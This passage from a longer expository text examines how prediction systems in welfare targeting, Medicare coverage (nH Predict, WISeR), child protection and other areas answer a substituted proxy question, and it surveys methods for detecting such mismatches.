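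Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues extend the comparison to other choices, such as the size of a cash payment, and calculate it from a programme's own data. They apply it to cash transfers in Ethiopia and employment services in Germany, and stress that no general theory can determine which investment matters most in a given programme. Their method improves on measuring only a score's accuracy, but its result depends on what the planner counts as good.

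Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, compare choosing individuals for aid with helping whole schools or neighbourhoods. They find that helping whole groups is more efficient when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individual hardship is difficult to predict. Helping groups also requires less personal information, and receiving aid is then a weaker sign that a particular person is poor.

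Their model assumes that aid raises everyone's welfare by the same amount, up to a maximum. This assumption makes ranking individuals by need the best possible policy, so the only question left is how precisely an agency should try to rank them. The results can help an agency decide how much to spend on finding people in need, but they can't be used to determine whether those people would gain the most.

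Local conditions also matter. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) argues that an earlier model of this kind cannot easily include differences between places in the cost of delivering services. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite 2025 research by Mashiat and others in which outreach to prevent evictions worked substantially better when it targeted individuals rather than neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Wisconsin result.

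In Wisconsin, five of more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the students who left without a diploma. Perdomo and colleagues think identifying struggling students is the easy part there, and that the state should concentrate on finding help that works. Some of that help, such as smaller classes or better buildings, goes to a whole school, so the state would not need to rank students to provide it.

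## Predicted length of stay in place of medical need in insurance coverage

A patient who meets the coverage rules for nursing care is entitled to it however many other people need it. An insurer deciding whether to keep paying therefore doesn't have to compare patients with one another, as an agency with too little housing or cash does. How long similar patients stayed is useful background, but it doesn't show whether this patient can go home. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest seller of private Medicare plans in the United States, patients and their families say the company used an estimate based on similar patients' stays to decide when to stop paying.

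These private plans are called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member. By 2023, more than half of the people eligible for Medicare had joined one of these plans.

### What the insurer has to decide

After a stroke or a bad fall, an older patient often moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and rehabilitation. Medicare covers up to 100 days there, but the patient pays a daily charge after day 20. A private Medicare plan must cover whatever traditional Medicare would, and the general test is whether the care is "reasonable and necessary".

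Huberty (2023), a lawyer who represents older patients in Wisconsin, explains in *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* that coverage for these stays depends on whether the patient needs skilled care. The patient doesn't have to be getting better, since skilled care may also keep a condition stable or slow its decline. Medicare does not pay for "custodial care", meaning help with things like bathing and dressing that requires no medical training.

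Insurers have a financial reason to apply the test strictly. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, estimates that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home.

### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will require. A document from 2019 gives one patient 16.6 days, based on the experience of "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. Huberty told a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023 that her office had seen this happen repeatedly.

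The intended question is whether a patient still needs skilled care today. The algorithm is trained to predict length of stay from earlier patients' records, as a proxy for that need. But a patient may leave early because a daughter can help at home or because an insurer has stopped paying, and in both cases the recorded stay is shorter than the patient medically needed.

### Ten patients with an average stay of 17 days

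Even a perfect estimate of average need would be wrong for most patients. Suppose ten patients look identical in the data, and the model correctly predicts that they will need 17 days on average. If they actually need 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 27 and 37 days, the average is within two days of what the patient needs in only two of the ten cases.

If the insurer stops paying after day 17, six patients are unaffected because they have already gone home. The other four lose 1, 5, 10 and 20 days of covered care, and the insurer does not give them the days that the first six left unused. The average paid stay falls from 17 days to 13.4. If the developers then retrained the model on the shortened stays, it would predict 13.4 days for the next ten patients like these, and a cut-off there would end coverage early for six of them.

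Better data might distinguish some of the patients who look identical, but the simplest way to find out which patients still need care on day 17 is to examine them that day.

Huberty described nine clients whose plans had stopped paying on the grounds that they needed only custodial care. These are five of them.

| Patient | Stay the doctors recommended | Coverage denied | Went home |
|---|---|---|---|
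| 71, seizure, pneumonia and broken hip | At least 4 weeks | Day 7 | Day 50 |
| 82, two broken ankles | At least 4 weeks | Day 15 | Day 30 |
| 78, broken shoulder, has a colostomy bag | At least 6–8 weeks | Day 17 | Day 41 |
| 86, uses a wheelchair, broken arm | 8 weeks | Day 17 | After day 78 |
| 75, stroke | At least 9 weeks | Day 33 | Day 134 |

The man with the broken shoulder could not change his colostomy bag with one hand, which greatly affected his need for nursing but which an average for shoulder fractures would not reflect. The table can't show how common such errors are, because patients whose coverage ended at the right time had no reason to call a lawyer. The date a patient went home is also an imperfect measure of need. The stroke patient's doctors thought a gap in therapy during his appeal had delayed his return home by weeks.

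### Allegations, replies and documents

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the algorithm override doctors. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* says the complaint accuses the company of disciplining and firing employees who departed from the predictions, and that plaintiffs paid up to $70,000 out of pocket for care.

The complaint draws on reporting by STAT, a health news site. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. If managers applied this goal to each patient, a prediction of 17 days would allow a difference of only about four hours, which staff could hardly achieve without cutting stays short. The goal could be harmless as an average over many patients, since paying for everyone's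 full stay in the example above gives an average of exactly 17 days.

UnitedHealth says it uses the tool just as a guide, and has told the Senate subcommittee that only a physician can make the final decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all the allegations. It admits that Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first named plaintiff, went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. These admissions don't establish why the coverage ended.

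The documents the subcommittee obtained establish less than the plaintiffs allege, but they show that staff used the tool early. A January 2022 presentation describes a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, replied that the presentation was mistaken if it implied that the algorithm decided who could enter a facility.

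Minutes from April 2021 describe another tool, which sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those a person had to review. In tests, reviews became faster and denials rose. According to the minutes, denials rose because the original review had missed evidence against approval. Even if that is right, it means that a tool can change the outcome while people make every final decision. The subcommittee suspects that some insurers pressed reviewers to follow predictions, and says such informal pressure is unlikely to appear in official documents.

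### Denial rates before and after naviHealth took over

UnitedHealthcare began moving its Medicare Advantage patients' post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year under naviHealth. The table shows what share of requests for each type of facility UnitedHealthcare initially denied.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
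| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Denials for skilled nursing facilities rose from about 3,000 a year to about 34,000. The company's denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators collected only this overall rate, so they could not have seen the rise in skilled nursing denials.

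The timing is weak evidence about nH Predict, although it fits the suspicion that automation increased denials. The figures cover requests for prior authorization, in which a plan decides before treatment whether to pay, while most complaints about predicted length of stay concern patients already in a facility. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing several other tools, and the denial rate for skilled nursing had nearly tripled in 2020, before the move to naviHealth.

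UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose enough to need an explanation, but insurers' denial rates don't show how much of that rise one algorithm caused. Humana had a contract with naviHealth from 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly, from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. CVS denied 19.7% of such requests in 2022, more than UnitedHealthcare did.

### Why successful appeals are weak evidence

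The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, according to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026). Posts that spread online in September 2026 described an AI with a "90% error rate", a story that Potter (2026) traces to 2023 in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

The share of appeals that succeed can't be used as the error rate for all denials, because the people who appeal are not typical. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, according to figures senators discussed at the 2023 hearing, patients or their doctors appealed 11% of prior authorization denials, and 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 denials, that means 110 appeals and 88 reversals. The insurers could have been wrong in anywhere from 8.8% of denials, if the 890 that weren't appealed were all correct, to 97.8%, if all 890 were mistaken.

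People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 80% too high an estimate for all denials. Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek of KFF, a health policy research organization, raised this caution at the U.S. Senate hearing, but added that many patients are very ill or don't know how to appeal, so plenty of mistaken denials may go unchallenged. Some reversals also reflect missing paperwork. Huberty says plans that settle often admit they lacked the patient's medical records when they denied coverage.

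The 80% figure also concerns prior authorization. When a plan stops paying during a stay, the patient gets two days' notice, and the first appeal goes to an outside review organization. Huberty says these reviewers usually uphold the denial after a cursory look, and that when they overturn it, the plan often issues another a few days later.

Checking a sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed, gives a better estimate of how many were wrong. The inspector general of the US health department did this for prior authorization denials from June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but over a full year it would amount to about 85,000 wrongly refused requests. The sample covered many kinds of care and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, so it doesn't measure nH Predict's errors either.

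### The case for predicting a stay

A predicted length of stay has good uses. A hospital can use it to start arranging help at home, and a facility can use it to estimate when a bed will be free. An insurer can also use the predicted discharge date as a reminder to check whether a patient still needs care.

The subcommittee acknowledges studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for instance by returning to hospital less often. These studies support the view that some stays are unnecessarily long, but they compare averages, so they cannot justify ending a particular patient's coverage on a particular day. Insurers also spend some of what they save on benefits that traditional Medicare lacks, such as dental care.

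### Federal rules on algorithms in coverage decisions

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued new rules in 2023 that took effect in January 2024. Under these rules, a plan may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care in that setting. Plans may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established.

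In February 2024 CMS clarified that a plan may use an algorithm to "assist" in predicting a length of stay, but must decide medical necessity from "the individual patient's circumstances". A plan that stops paying on day 17 because the model predicted 16.6 days breaks the rule, even if the prediction was right on average. The plan complies if it stops paying because someone examined the patient that day and found no further need for skilled care.

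The patient may get the same short letter in both cases, which makes the rule hard to enforce. The subcommittee criticized CMS for not explaining how plans should keep a prediction from influencing the reviewer. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools and report denials for each type of care, with audits where denials rise sharply. CMS had earlier declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used, saying the effort would outweigh the benefit.

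### The lawsuit in late 2026

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, these claims focus on whether the company honoured its contracts with members. The case therefore depends more on how UnitedHealth used nH Predict than on how accurate it was.

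In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over internal records about whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Those records could settle some of the questions that the Senate documents left open.

On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company had asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which restricts lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. When UnitedHealth submitted its new answer on 4 September, the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients as a class. The plaintiffs also had not proved their central allegation, that the algorithm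 determined when coverage ended.

### Medicare's pilot of automated prior authorization

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026 it began requiring it for more than a dozen procedures in six states, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). The procedures include steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. WISeR is used to check whether a procedure meets the coverage rules, not to predict how long a patient will need care.

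Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. Hanson explains in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. This gives them a reason to refuse care that patients need. CMS therefore requires a clinician to review every denial, adjusts the companies' pay based on quality, and withholds a company's payment for any case the patient wins on appeal.

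Under the last safeguard, a company would lose its payment on only about 9% of its denials if patients appealed about as rarely, and won about as often, as they do in Medicare Advantage.

Clinical review seems to make more difference. In Texas, the first review approved about 62% of requests. Physicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

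The pilot started badly. Between January and March, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs and missing decisions. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. CMS questioned whether the Washington contractor was following the guidance, citing its denial patterns. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks.

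Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that other government records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records by suing CMS. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

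WISeR's effect on spending may be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* finds that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the covered services, and that spending on them has risen largely because of higher prices, which prior authorization does not directly affect.

In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the WISeR pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December. CMS has said it may later add more services and regions.

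## Finding a substituted question by examining the target

The patients who objected to the UK liver score's five-year limit in 2015 had only the plan to judge it by. Anyone who knows what a system predicts and what decision the prediction informs can check for a substituted question in the same way. Formal tests can later measure how much a mismatch matters.

### Four checks that need no outcome data

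Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe a fictional US state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and a risk evaluation, in which a model estimates their chance of having an accident within a year. Because accidents are rare, the developers train the model on speeding violations. A reviewer could examine this system in four steps:

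1. Write the intended question and the predicted variable side by side, each as a full sentence.
2. Suppose every prediction is correct, and ask whether acting on it would be right.
3. Read the definition of the target before the list of inputs.
4. Give the model invented people who differ in one respect, and look for rankings that nobody would defend.

In West Dakota, the intended question is "Would this teenager drive safely?" The predicted variable is "Will the police record a speeding violation against this person within a year?" Writing both as full sentences helps show the difference, because a short label such as "driver risk" fits both. The sentence for the predicted variable should include who makes the record and over what period. Here the police make it, so a teenager who speeds only on empty country roads may count as safe.

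Guerdan and colleagues call the second step the Oracle Test and credit it to a 2018 paper by Chouldechova and others. A perfect model makes no prediction errors, so any remaining objection must concern the target or how people use the prediction. If West Dakota could predict every speeding ticket, it would still license reckless drivers whom the police never catch. Predicting accidents would be better, but the state would then refuse a license to a careful teenager whom a drunk driver is going to hit.

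The same step can expose confusion between risk and benefit. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is leaving because they are moving to another city. Liu, Barocas and colleagues point out in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* that each person usually has many possible interventions, and a predicted outcome doesn't show which one to choose.

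Sometimes this check shows that the target is fairly sound. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues suggested using predicted deaths to decide who should get a new hip or knee, since a patient who dies within a year gains little from the operation. They estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with healthier ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that this means nearly four mistaken postponements for each futile operation avoided. That objection is serious, but it is about accuracy, because a perfect model would make no such mistakes. Even with a perfect model, some survivors would have complications and gain little, and some dying patients might still want the operation, but these objections seem smaller.

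The third step matters because a sensible list of inputs can make a score look better than it is. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants, takes in criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency. Jacobs and Wallach expect its scores to look plausible because the tool draws on several criminological theories. A reviewer who starts with the inputs could spend the whole review debating whether it is fair to ask about someone's friends, and miss that the documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Whatever the inputs, the score would still predict arrests rather than crimes. If the documentation doesn't define the target, the developer's accuracy claims may reveal it, since the developer must have measured accuracy against some recorded outcome.

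### Invented cases that differ in one respect

Comparing two cases can reveal a fault in how a system measures something. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system measured monthly income by adding up the wages a person received in a one-month period, with a start date set by when they claimed. Suppose two claimants each earn £1,000 a month and receive their wages on 30 March and 29 April. One claimant's period runs from 30 March to 29 April and the other's from 1 to 30 April. The system would record an income of £2,000 for the first claimant and £1,000 for the second, and pay the first less. Human Rights Watch reported this fault after it had harmed claimants. Jacobs and Wallach think the developers might have anticipated it by checking whether the start date affected the measured income.

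A tester can change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the claim date, or one that should, such as how many years a patient would gain beyond the fifth. Writing down the expected result before running the model helps, because people can easily explain away odd results afterwards. The public liver calculator let patients make such comparisons.

An odd result is worth investigating, but it may reflect a real pattern in the data. Wang and colleagues cite a model that rated hospital patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted than other patients. Patients with asthma were in fact readmitted less often, because hospitals more often sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. But a hospital that used the score to decide who needed less care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients safe.

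Testing an algorithm on invented cases can't reveal a problem that depends on information missing from its inputs. The cost algorithm in the US care programmes would give two patients with identical insurance claims the same score, as a tester would expect, even if one was sicker and had gone without care. Comparing the written questions, "Who is sickest?" and "Who will cost most?", is a better way to find this kind of problem.

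### Frameworks for a fuller review

Jacobs and Wallach treat a target as a measurement and assess its reliability and construct validity. A reliable measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, which Universal Credit failed to do. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to the scores that many US school districts give teachers based on changes in pupils' test results. The example for predictive validity is invented.

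| Aspect | Question | Teacher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | One respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It counts only test results |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be sound? | Another teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
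| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Teachers at schools with more poor pupils score lower, so it may partly measure poverty |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that nobody used to build it? | Pupils of high-scoring teachers should, for example, be more likely to finish school |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Scores that vary this much would support few ideas about good teaching |
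| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Districts have fired teachers over low scores, and others "teach to the test" |

Some of these aspects provide much weaker evidence than others. Looking plausible is only a minimum requirement, and agreement with another measure can even mislead, since COMPAS would probably agree with any other score based on arrests. Researchers have since applied the framework well beyond public services. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), for example, uses it to examine language models that act as judges.

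Guerdan and colleagues concentrate on how the recorded target comes about, and they identify five sources of what they call target variable bias. A bank that wants to predict who would repay a loan could face all five:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the record and what the bank cares about. For example, it may count late payments as a sign of poor credit when some customers simply have irregular paydays.
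- Intervention effects occur when the bank's decision changes the outcome. A high interest rate makes default more likely.
- Selective labels mean that the bank sees outcomes only for some people. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.
- Selection bias arises when past decisions depended on applicants' characteristics. If loan officers rejected most young applicants, the records contain few young borrowers, and those few may be unusual.
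- Confounding occurs when something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as what an applicant said about a new job in an interview.

When a decision has no effect on the outcome, as in an experiment where people guess the number of jellybeans in a jar, only measurement error can arise. Such tasks are convenient for researchers but unlike most real decisions. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people use algorithmic predictions. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the recorded outcome was the one that mattered, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

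Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, ask whether an organisation should use an algorithm at all. Their minimum conditions are validity, agreement with the values of the people affected, and reliability over time and in different settings. They put validity first because it is hard to judge whether a model is fair when it doesn't predict what people think it predicts. They also prefer open questions to a checklist, because a checklist can encourage a team to treat the evaluation as a formality after it has already decided to launch.

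### A child protection hotline, question by question

Coston and colleagues sketch a review in five parts and illustrate it with hypothetical answers for a child protection hotline.

1. **The decision.** A call screener hears a report about a child and decides whether caseworkers should investigate. The screener can use the caller's allegations and official records about everyone involved. The screener should send the report for investigation if the child may be in immediate danger or at risk of later harm or neglect.
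2. **Construct validity.** The reviewers imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, and decide what they would ask it. Here they would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They then compare that question with the outcomes on record. One is whether somebody calls the hotline about the child again, but people can call when there is no harm and fail to call when there is. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. Another outcome is whether the authorities remove the child from home, which the records show only for reports that caseworkers investigated. The investigation may itself change the outcome if the family gets help.
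3. **Internal validity.** The reviewers look for a plausible causal link between each input and harm. An earlier finding of neglect may indicate a higher risk, while a grandmother who regularly looks after the child may reduce it.
4. **External validity.** The reviewers compare the people in the records with those the model will score. In the example, the records cover 2015 to 2020, but in 2019 the state extended the legal duty to report suspected abuse to teachers and sports coaches. Later calls probably include some that nobody would have made before.
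5. **Trade-offs.** The reviewers state what they expect to gain. Screeners rarely have time to read all the records, so a model might flag a risk that the caller did not mention.

Coston and colleagues leave the final judgement to the people who would use the model or live with its effects. These answers give the hotline a reasonable case for using a model to summarise long records, but a weak case for treating its score as a measure of danger. Even a perfect forecast of removals would only predict what the authorities will do. A model trained on past outcomes could also give low scores to the kinds of families that investigations had helped, and so direct help away from similar families in future.

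### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool of this kind, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its developers trained it to predict two outcomes from official records. For reports that caseworkers had investigated, it predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. For the rest, it predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years.

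In 2017 the developers put the tool's accuracy at 77% for foster care and 73% for repeat reports, and compared it to that of a mammogram. They later found these estimates too optimistic because of data leakage, in which a model gets information during development that it would not have in real use. Even without this error, the figures would have measured how well the tool predicted foster care and repeat reports, not abuse.

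Wang and colleagues describe two further problems, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's research. A high score brings more scrutiny, which makes the authorities more likely to remove the child, so the tool can help cause the outcome it predicts. Its data also come from public services, which record families who rely on public therapy but not those who pay for private therapy, so the tool may partly predict poverty.

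The developers had a good reply to some of this. They found, as Coston and colleagues report, that children with a high predicted risk of removal were also more likely to go to hospital later with an injury. They had not trained the tool on hospital visits, and hospitals record injuries independently of the child protection agency, so this is real evidence of predictive validity. It supports using foster care as a rough proxy for physical harm, but it is weaker evidence about neglect, which may never lead to an injury.

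### Screeners who overrode the score

Call screeners were deciding whether a child was in danger, sometimes that same day, while the tool's predictions covered the next two years. They also heard the caller's account, which official records do not contain. Screeners told researchers in interviews that they knew the tool's predictions did not match their own aims.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the scores alone. According to Wang and colleagues, following the scores would have led the county to investigate reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about White children. Cheng and colleagues found a gap of 9 points with the screeners' decisions. Screeners disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. They told the researchers that they considered the family's whole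 situation and allowed for the tool's limits.

More evidence came from a technical fault that, for a time, made the tool display wrong scores for some reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The families could not have corrected these errors because they did not know about them.

The Associated Press reported in 2022 that county officials responded to Cheng and colleagues' findings by calling the research hypothetical and saying that screeners can always override the tool. The county did not let the tool decide alone. But nobody could tell how much the staff were correcting the tool without the hypothetical comparison between their decisions and the ones it would have made alone.

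A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the screeners made better decisions for children. Researchers have no full record of which children came to harm, so they can't check each override. Judging overrides by later foster care placements would favour the tool, since its developers trained it to predict those. Guerdan and colleagues add that no experiment they reviewed had separated justified doubts about a target from a general dislike of algorithms.

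Still, overrides are an easy source of evidence that most organisations already have. A manager can ask staff to give a reason for each override and look for patterns. If screeners keep writing that a family has a long record of using public services but the child is safe, the manager should question the target before pressing staff to follow the scores. A lack of overrides is less informative, since doctors in the hospital that used the cost algorithm corrected little of the disparity even though the target was badly wrong.

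### Eight systems with the same weakness

Wang and colleagues argue that such mismatches recur in a class of systems they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, and an organisation then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight for close study because the decisions were important and the systems widely used. The table is based on their summary.

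| System | What it is meant to predict | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if released before trial | Arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeat reports within two years |
| HireVue | Job performance | A measure of success after joining a firm |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies, for example enrolment until next autumn |
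| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high risk |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy |

"Against Predictive Optimization" reports concrete evidence of a mismatch for COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and ImpactPro, and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other five systems it examines. This is good evidence that the problem recurs in important systems, but it can't show how common serious mismatches are, because the eight are not a random sample. Almost any target is a proxy, so the size of a mismatch matters more than its existence. Velogica's mismatch looks much smaller than ImpactPro's, since an insurer cares directly about deaths and lapsed policies.

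Target mismatch is one of seven objections. The others are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on, people's futures are hard to predict, errors fall unequally on different groups, people cannot properly contest decisions, and people may game the system. The researchers turned these objections into 27 questions, two to five on each, for campaigners, journalists and developers. They think developers who cannot answer the questions satisfactorily should not go ahead.

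Critics usually have to prove harm after a system is in use. Moving the burden of proof to developers seems right for decisions like removing a child from their family or jailing a defendant, especially because developers hold most of the information. Wang and colleagues would require less proof from a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday.

### Older rules and human judgment

One reply is that organisations used proxies long before they had machine learning. A welfare office may want to help people who deserve it, but instead help households below a certain income with a minimum number of children. Wang and colleagues, citing Johnson and Zhang, acknowledge that such rules are often crude, that officials seldom test whether they work, and that well-organised groups can get themselves included. Human judgment can also be biased and inconsistent. A judge who relies on intuition may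 never state what they are trying to predict, whereas critics can at least examine a written target.

A fair review therefore compares an algorithm with whatever would replace it, and the alternative is sometimes better. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, US states gave priority to broad groups instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. They used age as a proxy for risk, but they vaccinated health workers early partly because those workers had put themselves in danger for others. People could understand the categories, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come. The long public debate over kidney allocation had similar advantages. Where nobody can predict success well, Wang and colleagues also suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

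### Keeping the prediction and changing the decision rule

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, give a different reply, based on welfare economics. They consider a planner who has a limited number of places and cares about both good outcomes and fairness between groups. The planner wants to know an outcome Y* but has data only on a measured outcome Ỹ, which may be biased against one group. They show that the planner should still train the most accurate possible model of Ỹ, using every informative input, including group membership. The planner then converts the predictions of Ỹ into estimates of Y* and ranks people by

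ψ(g) × θ*(g, w)

θ*(g, w) is the estimated average of Y* for people in group g with characteristics w, and ψ(g) is the weight the planner gives to good outcomes in that group. The planner fills the places in order, starting at the top of the ranking.

Suppose an employer uses predicted performance reviews as a stand-in for productivity. Applicant A has a 65% chance of a good review, and Applicant B, who is from a disadvantaged group, has a 48% chance. The employer believes that managers give good reviews to only 80% of the productive workers in B's group, never give them to unproductive ones, and judge A's group accurately. B's chance of being productive is then 0.48 / 0.8 = 60%, still below A's 65%. If the employer also gives outcomes in B's group a weight of 1.2, B's score rises to 0.72 and B gets the job. People can dispute the factual correction from 48% to 60% separately from the value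 judgment behind the weight of 1.2.

This method is a useful way to organise the problem, and it shows that a biased measure can still contain valuable information. The planner should ignore the data only if Ỹ contains no information about Y*. But the employer still has to examine the target. The 80% comes from the employer's beliefs, because the data contain only reviews. If managers also underrate quiet people, the employer has to know that too, or the ranking within each group will be wrong.

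An organisation that can estimate the correction well may also be able to choose a better target. The researchers who studied the US care programmes did this when they trained a model on records of illness. Correcting the predictions makes more sense when there are some good measurements, but too few to train a model on.

The simplest version of the method also requires using group membership, which US employers generally may not do in hiring. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* questions the separation between predicting and allocating. A prediction that influences who gets help changes the outcome, so it is unclear what would make the prediction accurate. Rambachan and colleagues can avoid part of this problem by defining Y* as the benefit of getting a place, but the planner then needs evidence about treatment effects.

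They also consider private firms, some of which want to discriminate. In their model, a regulator can safely let firms use any predictive input if they disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. This result assumes that applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, regardless of group. Few outsiders get that much information today, but they could do the first three checks with only the target's name and definition.

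## Statistical tests for a substituted question

A target's definition can show that the target differs from the intended question, but not how much the difference changes who gets help. Statistical tests can estimate this if the tester has information beyond held-out records of the target.

### Calibration against a second outcome

The simplest test is the one that exposed the cost algorithm in US care programmes. The tester takes people with the same score and compares the average of a different measure across groups. Let R be the score, G the group and Z a second measure of the construct, which the developers did not use as the target. At each score s, the tester calculates

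Δ(s) = E[Z | R = s, G = a] − E[Z | R = s, G = b]

If Δ(s) is zero, people with score s have the same average Z in both groups. If it is positive, people in group a have a higher average Z than people in group b with the same score.

Suppose a city sends a nurse to older residents at risk of a bad fall. Its model predicts who will call an ambulance in the next year, and the nurse visits everyone the model places in the high band. The city also surveys residents about their falls before the visits start.

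| Score band | Called an ambulance, lives with others | Called an ambulance, lives alone | Had a bad fall, lives with others | Had a bad fall, lives alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| Middle | 15% | 15% | 36% | 50% |
| High | 30% | 31% | 50% | 62% |

The score is almost perfectly calibrated for ambulance calls, the outcome it predicts. But at every score level, people who live alone fall more often than people who live with others, perhaps because their falls are less likely to lead to a call when nobody else is there to make it. People in the middle band who live alone fall as often as people in the high band who live with others, but only the high band gets a nurse.

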